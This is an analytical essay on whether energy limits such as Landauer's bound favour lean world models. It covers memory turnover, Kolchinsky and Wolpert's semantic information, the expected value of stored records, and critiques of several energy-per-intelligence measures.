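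Limited capacity forces the reasoner to discard some information even if energy is unlimited, but it doesn't determine which information. The energy results are relevant to that choice because they show that some information takes more energy to hold than other information.

### What a finite memory leaves out

The capacity premise follows from counting states. Suppose the reasoner's memory has 10 bits and its surroundings have 30. The memory then has about a thousand states and the surroundings about a billion, so the memory can't have a different state for each state of the surroundings. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either system, so the memory holds at most 10 bits about its surroundings. If all states of the surroundings are equally likely, at least 20 bits remain unknown.

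A small memory can hold a complete model of a regular world. If the 30 bits are ten copies of the same 3 bits, a 3-bit memory captures them all. The two-state memory for the Even Process also predicts better than any finite list of past symbols. How much a reasoner has to leave out therefore depends on how redundant its world is. It can also leave information where it is and look again when it needs it. Counting bits doesn't determine what to leave out, since a memory full of random facts can fit within the limit as well as one full of useful facts.

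The overwriting premise follows if new information keeps arriving. A memory of 10¹⁵ bits that records ten million new bits a second is full after about three years, and a larger memory just takes longer to fill.

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, consider a reasoner that never has to reuse its memory because it receives blank bits from outside. Copying into blank memory is logically reversible, so a reasoner that worked slowly enough could record any amount of information while producing almost no heat. But preparing the blank bits takes energy, since each stores kT ln 2 of free energy. The premise therefore holds for a reasoner that reuses its memory or has to spend energy to get new memory, but not for one that receives blank memory without spending any.

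### Turnover costs more than size

Landauer's bound doesn't depend on what a memory is about, so the energy needed to overwrite memory gives a reasoner a reason to write less, but no reason to favour predictive information over any other kind.

That preference comes from how often the information has to change. Suppose one feature of the world changes about once a second and another about once a year, and the reasoner keeps a one-bit record of each. Keeping the first record accurate for a year takes about 30 million updates, while the second takes about one. Clearing records reversibly helps little, because the old value must still exist somewhere else. The result of Still and colleagues supports the same conclusion for a system that doesn't influence its signal.

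However, a record that no longer carries any information about the present causes no further waste, because the next change in the environment has none to destroy. Keeping the record takes no power if its states are long-lived. Old records take up space, but the thermodynamic results imply waste only when a memory loses information that was still accurate.

These results therefore favour a memory with low turnover, which need not be small. A large archive that rarely changes can dissipate less than a few bits that change constantly. The energy premise supports a lean world model only if "lean" means that the model requires little updating.

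### Whether the bound constrains any known reasoner

Takahashi and Hayashi put the power of a human brain at about 20 watts. At a body temperature of 310 K, this would pay for

$$\frac{20}{1.381\times10^{-23}\times310\times\ln 2} \approx 6.7\times10^{21}$$

bit erasures a second at Landauer's bound.

Suppose a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and each stores 10 bits. These are round numbers, and the second is probably too high. Erasing all 10¹⁵ bits every second would take at least 3 microwatts, or 0.000015% of the brain's power. Allowing 100 kT per bit for speed and reliability raises this to 0.4 milliwatts, or 0.002%.

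Natural selection could hardly act on a saving of 3 microwatts. As a rule of thumb in population genetics, chance outweighs selection when a fitness advantage is smaller than about one divided by the effective population size. If the saving raised fitness by the same proportion as it cut the brain's power use, selection could favour it only in populations of several million or more. Bacteria have such populations, but by the earlier estimate for *E. coli*, the waste from lost information is tiny compared with the energy that one signalling network uses. Landauer's bound doesn't seem to constrain either kind of organism, and computers also use far more energy than the bound requires. It could matter to molecular machines that use a few kT per step.

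If the brain spent all its power on 10¹⁴ synaptic signals a second, each signal would take about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or nearly 50 million kT. That is within a factor of ten of the estimated energy needed to send one bit along a millimetre of wire on a chip. A reasoner that uses this much energy to send signals has good reason to limit what it stores and processes.

Replacing Landauer's bound with the energy that real systems use makes the energy premise much stronger, but it also changes the argument. The energy needed to send a signal depends on the distance it travels and on the hardware, not on whether its content predicts anything. Some energy use also depends on the size of the memory instead of its turnover, as when a body maintains synapses or a circuit refreshes memory cells. The argument becomes an economic one that would work just as well if Landauer's bound were zero. Memory uses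 energy, so a reasoner should keep the memory that gives the most benefit for the energy it uses.

### Predictive information and useful information

The most predictive information isn't always the most useful. Suppose a threat comes from the left or the right at random at each moment, and an animal survives only if it dodges the correct way. The animal needs one bit about the present threat, but that bit predicts nothing about the next threat, so all of it counts as non-predictive. By contrast, the number of stones in a distant desert may stay the same for centuries. A record of that number would predict it almost perfectly but be of no use to the animal.

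Information is useful only relative to a purpose, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, take that purpose to be the system's own survival. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing. They measure how well the system maintains its existence with a "viability function", which in their main version is minus the entropy of the system's state at some later time τ. They use entropy because only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of an organism's matter are alive, so a system with high entropy is very unlikely to be in a living state. They cite an estimate that the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have about 2⁴⁶ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements for each one that makes a living cell.

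Correlation alone doesn't show that a system needs its information, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert use a scrambling test:

1. Start with the actual probabilities for the system and its environment together, let both evolve until τ, and calculate the viability.
2. Start again with the same systems and the same environments, but pair them at random. This removes all the mutual information without changing either side's own statistics. The resulting drop in viability is the value of the information.
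3. Try partial scrambles, in which the system can distinguish groups of environmental states but not the states within a group. Find the one that preserves the least mutual information without changing the viability.
4. The mutual information that is left is the semantic information.

Moving rocks between fields barely changes how long they last, so the information they carry about their fields has almost no value. Birds that have hidden food are more likely to die if they are moved to unfamiliar forests. If a system stores one bit specifying which of two places contains its food and 1,000 bits that don't affect its survival, only the first bit counts as semantic information under this test.

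In a simulated example, food is in one of five places in a row, with equal probability, and the agent starts in the middle place knowing where the food is. The agent can eat any food within one place of it, and it dies if it goes without food for too long. It has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information about the food's location. But it can eat from any of the three middle places without moving, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the far left, at the far right or somewhere between. These have probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%, which gives 1.37 bits of semantic information. The other 0.95 bits make no difference to survival.

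If the food stays where it is until the agent eats it, all 2.32 bits are predictive during that time. None of them would count as waste under the measure of Still and colleagues, but 41% are useless by the scrambling test. A reasoner that kept only predictive information could therefore keep far more than it needs.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition depends on several choices, including the system's boundary, the time τ and the initial probabilities. Low entropy is also an imperfect measure of survival. As they point out, a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could score well even if it became a different kind of thing. The test may also have more than one answer. If an animal knows of two equally good food sources and has time to reach only one, scrambling its information about either source does no harm, but scrambling both does.

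A reasoner may also have purposes other than survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that continuing to exist is almost always necessary for achieving anything else over time. This is a good reason to count the information a reasoner needs to survive, but not to treat all other information as useless. If a reasoner's task is to prove theorems, most of the information relevant to that task is probably unnecessary for its survival.

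### Keeping records for unknown uses

A reasoner deciding what to discard usually doesn't know what it will need. Suppose that keeping a record costs c, the reasoner will need it with probability p, and having it then brings a benefit b. Keeping it is worthwhile on average if

$$p\,b > c$$

In an example from Kolchinsky and Wolpert, a hamburger containing a million joules of free energy is in one of two places, and the system has time to visit only one. Without information it finds the hamburger half the time, so one bit specifying the location gains it 500,000 joules on average. At 300 K, the minimum work to acquire this bit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the bit required no other energy, acquiring it would yield a net gain on average even if the chance of ever needing it were one in 10²⁶.

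A practical memory uses much more energy. Suppose it uses 5 × 10⁻¹² watts to hold each bit, a plausible order of magnitude for a memory chip that needs refreshing. Holding one bit for a year then takes about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ joules, and the break-even probability is about one in three billion. The reasoner could therefore hold about three billion bits (about 400 megabytes) for a year and break even if one of them located the hamburger.

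The table applies the same storage cost to three records of 20 bits each, with invented benefits.

| Record | Chance of use within a year | Benefit if used | Expected benefit per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to a regular water hole | 100% | 1,000 J | 50 J |
| Site of a spring that matters only in a drought | 1% | 1,000,000 J | 500 J |
| Shape of yesterday's clouds | 0.0001% | 1,000 J | 0.00005 J |

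If recording takes as much energy as it does in practice, the clouds aren't worth recording, but the other two records are worth making. If it takes only the minimum set by Landauer's bound, all three are worth making. If the memory has room for only one, the reasoner should keep the record of where the spring is, although it will probably be useless this year. A measure of one-step prediction would miss this record's value in most years. The scrambling test would also miss it if τ were short or the initial probabilities left out droughts.

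These results depend heavily on p, which the reasoner has to estimate. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1% chance of use to any record that nobody has needed in 98 years. Under this rule, the cloud record is worth 0.5 joules per bit, thousands of times the energy needed to store it. A reasoner that instead treats "never used so far" as "never useful" will discard the record of the spring. Neither rule distinguishes between the two records. Doing so requires some understanding of droughts and clouds, so the reasoner has to use its existing world model to decide what to add to it.

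Storing information is less valuable when it can be recovered. If a search using 10,000 joules would find the spring again, keeping the record saves at most that much, and the expected benefit of the record falls to 5 joules per bit. The same applies to results that a reasoner can derive again. Holding a 20-bit result for a year takes about 0.003 joules in this memory. If deriving it takes 0.001 joules, a reasoner that needs it once a year should derive it each time, while one that needs it ten times a year should store it.

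Xu and Li (2025), in *Information Physics of Intelligence*, present this trade-off as a physical law with a critical point at which deriving an answer becomes better than retrieving it. The trade-off is real, but their thermodynamic basis for it is weak. They treat every step of inference as irreversible, but reversible computers show that it need not be. They also start from a lower limit on energy multiplied by time and then replace its constant with kT ln 2, which is an energy, so their version of Landauer's bound doesn't follow from their premise.

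### Measures of intelligence per joule

Several recent proposals include energy in a definition of intelligence or in a standard for comparing intelligent systems. If one of them were well founded, it might strengthen the argument that energy costs favour a lean world model.

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, divides a system's power P by its intelligence I, a weighted score for performance on a set of tasks. The main result rests on the assumption that I is at most αN, where N is the number of irreversible bit operations and α is a constant. Each such operation releases at least kT ln 2, so over a time τ

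$$\frac{P}{I} \ge \frac{kT\ln 2}{\alpha\,\tau}$$

Perrier justifies the assumption by arguing that planning merges possible histories and overwrites memory, and lists it among the paper's limitations. This limitation is serious because a given score doesn't require a fixed number of erasures. A reversible program can give the same answers as an ordinary one with far fewer erasures.

A sequel has more bearing on world models. Perrier (2026), in *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II*, compares stored structure, such as trained weights or a circuit's layout, to a chemical catalyst: it makes a whole class of tasks cheaper and remains available afterwards. If Γ is the factor by which the structure reduces the number of irreversible operations, then

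$$\log_2\Gamma \le I_{\text{alg}} + \text{constant}$$

I_alg is the number of bits by which the structure shortens the shortest description of the task class. Ten bits allow a speed-up of at most about a thousand, apart from the constant. A table of past answers doesn't give a lasting speed-up, because it doesn't help to describe new cases. Writing the structure also takes energy, so it saves energy overall only after enough uses. If writing it takes 1,000 erasures and each use saves 10, the savings equal the energy used to write it after 100 uses, assuming every erasure takes the same energy.

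This supports storing general rules rather than particular cases if the reasoner will meet many cases of the same kind. But the theorem assumes that solving a task means searching for a program that describes its class, and that the computation required doubles with each additional bit of program length. A reasoner that solves problems in other ways may not be subject to the same limit.

Takahashi and Hayashi propose measuring how many new bits about the structure of its environment an agent stores per joule, and its control capacity per joule. Control capacity is the most information that the agent's actions can carry to its later observations. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight outcomes has a control capacity of three bits. For learning, they derive a limit of 1/(kT ln 2), or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule of heat at 300 K. The derivation assumes that the agent reuses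 its memory, that the memory's entropy doesn't change over a cycle, and that the agent obeys an existing thermodynamic inequality for learning. For control, they suggest a similar figure as a plausible benchmark but don't prove it.

Takahashi and Hayashi's worked example compares two language models with 410 million and about 1 billion parameters. The larger model needs 0.45 fewer bits to encode each token (a word or part of a word) of a test text, and its training took an estimated 4.4 × 10⁹ joules more. Over a billion tokens, it saves 4.5 × 10⁸ bits, or about 0.1 bits per extra joule. They acknowledge that this figure depends on conventions. With a test text a thousand times longer, the same comparison would give about 100 bits per joule, because this proxy measure counts the bits saved on the test rather than the information stored in the model. It therefore can't be used to determine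 how far the models are from the theoretical limit.

They also suggest that maximising learned structure per joule favours predictive structure over noise. This is largely true by definition, because whoever designs the benchmark decides what counts as structure.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2025) defines intelligence as the goal-directed work an agent brings about per nat of information it processes irreversibly. The energy this processing requires has a simple formula if the agent's memory states are stable and change slowly, which Fagan assumes. The theory takes the goals as given, and the measure is undefined for an agent that does everything reversibly. The measure also depends on the equipment the agent controls. If the goal is to heat a building, a thermostat connected to a one-megawatt heater scores a million times as high as one that processes the same information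 but is connected to a one-watt heater.

Djordjevic objects that such measures credit internal structure whether or not it is useful, and proposes counting only information relevant to a system's survival or goals. In the paper's comparison of imaginary agents, one that memorises a table acquires the same useful bit as one that learns the rule, but also stores the irrelevant bit. With assumed totals of 16 erasures for the rule and 24 for the table, the rule learner acquires 50% more useful information for the same energy. It also scores higher in simulated environments with varying numbers of irrelevant bits, at 1.00 against 0.54. The example shows how a lean model can both use less energy and generalise better, but Djordjevic acknowledges that physics alone doesn't determine what counts as useful.

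None of these measures gives a physical reason to prefer useful information, because each is a count of energy that takes the tasks, the goals or the relevant structure as given.

### The case for a lean model and the case against it

The best case for the argument doesn't depend on how much energy a lean model saves. Suppose scrambling part of a reasoner's memory would never affect how well it achieves its goals. Discarding that part would lose nothing and save at least a little energy or space. A reasoner that knows what it will need, and can discard the rest without using any resources, should therefore keep only what it needs. In practice, the saving is large enough to matter, and a model with more memory states is also more likely to overfit a short sample. If the reasoner's goals depend on anticipating a world that changes slowly, most of the information it needs will also be predictive.

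The case against is that real reasoners don't know what they will need, and finding out isn't free. Suppose that storing a bit costs one unit of energy, 90% of incoming bits will never matter, and judging whether a bit will matter costs three units. Storing everything costs one unit per bit. Judging every bit and storing only the useful ones costs 3.1 units. In general, if a fraction u of the bits is useful, storage costs s per bit and a reliable judgement costs a per bit, being selective saves energy only if

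$$a < (1-u)\,s$$

At Landauer's bound, s is so small that almost any practical method of judging what to keep would use more energy than it saved. Simple rules, such as recording only what changes or forgetting records long unused, can use much less energy, but the second rule would also discard the record of the drought spring.

Energy limits can therefore favour either a lean world model or a fuller one. They favour a lean model when storing and updating information takes a lot of energy and relevance is easy to judge. When storage takes little energy but judging relevance takes a lot of computation, a reasoner that is short of energy may do better to keep nearly everything until its storage is full.
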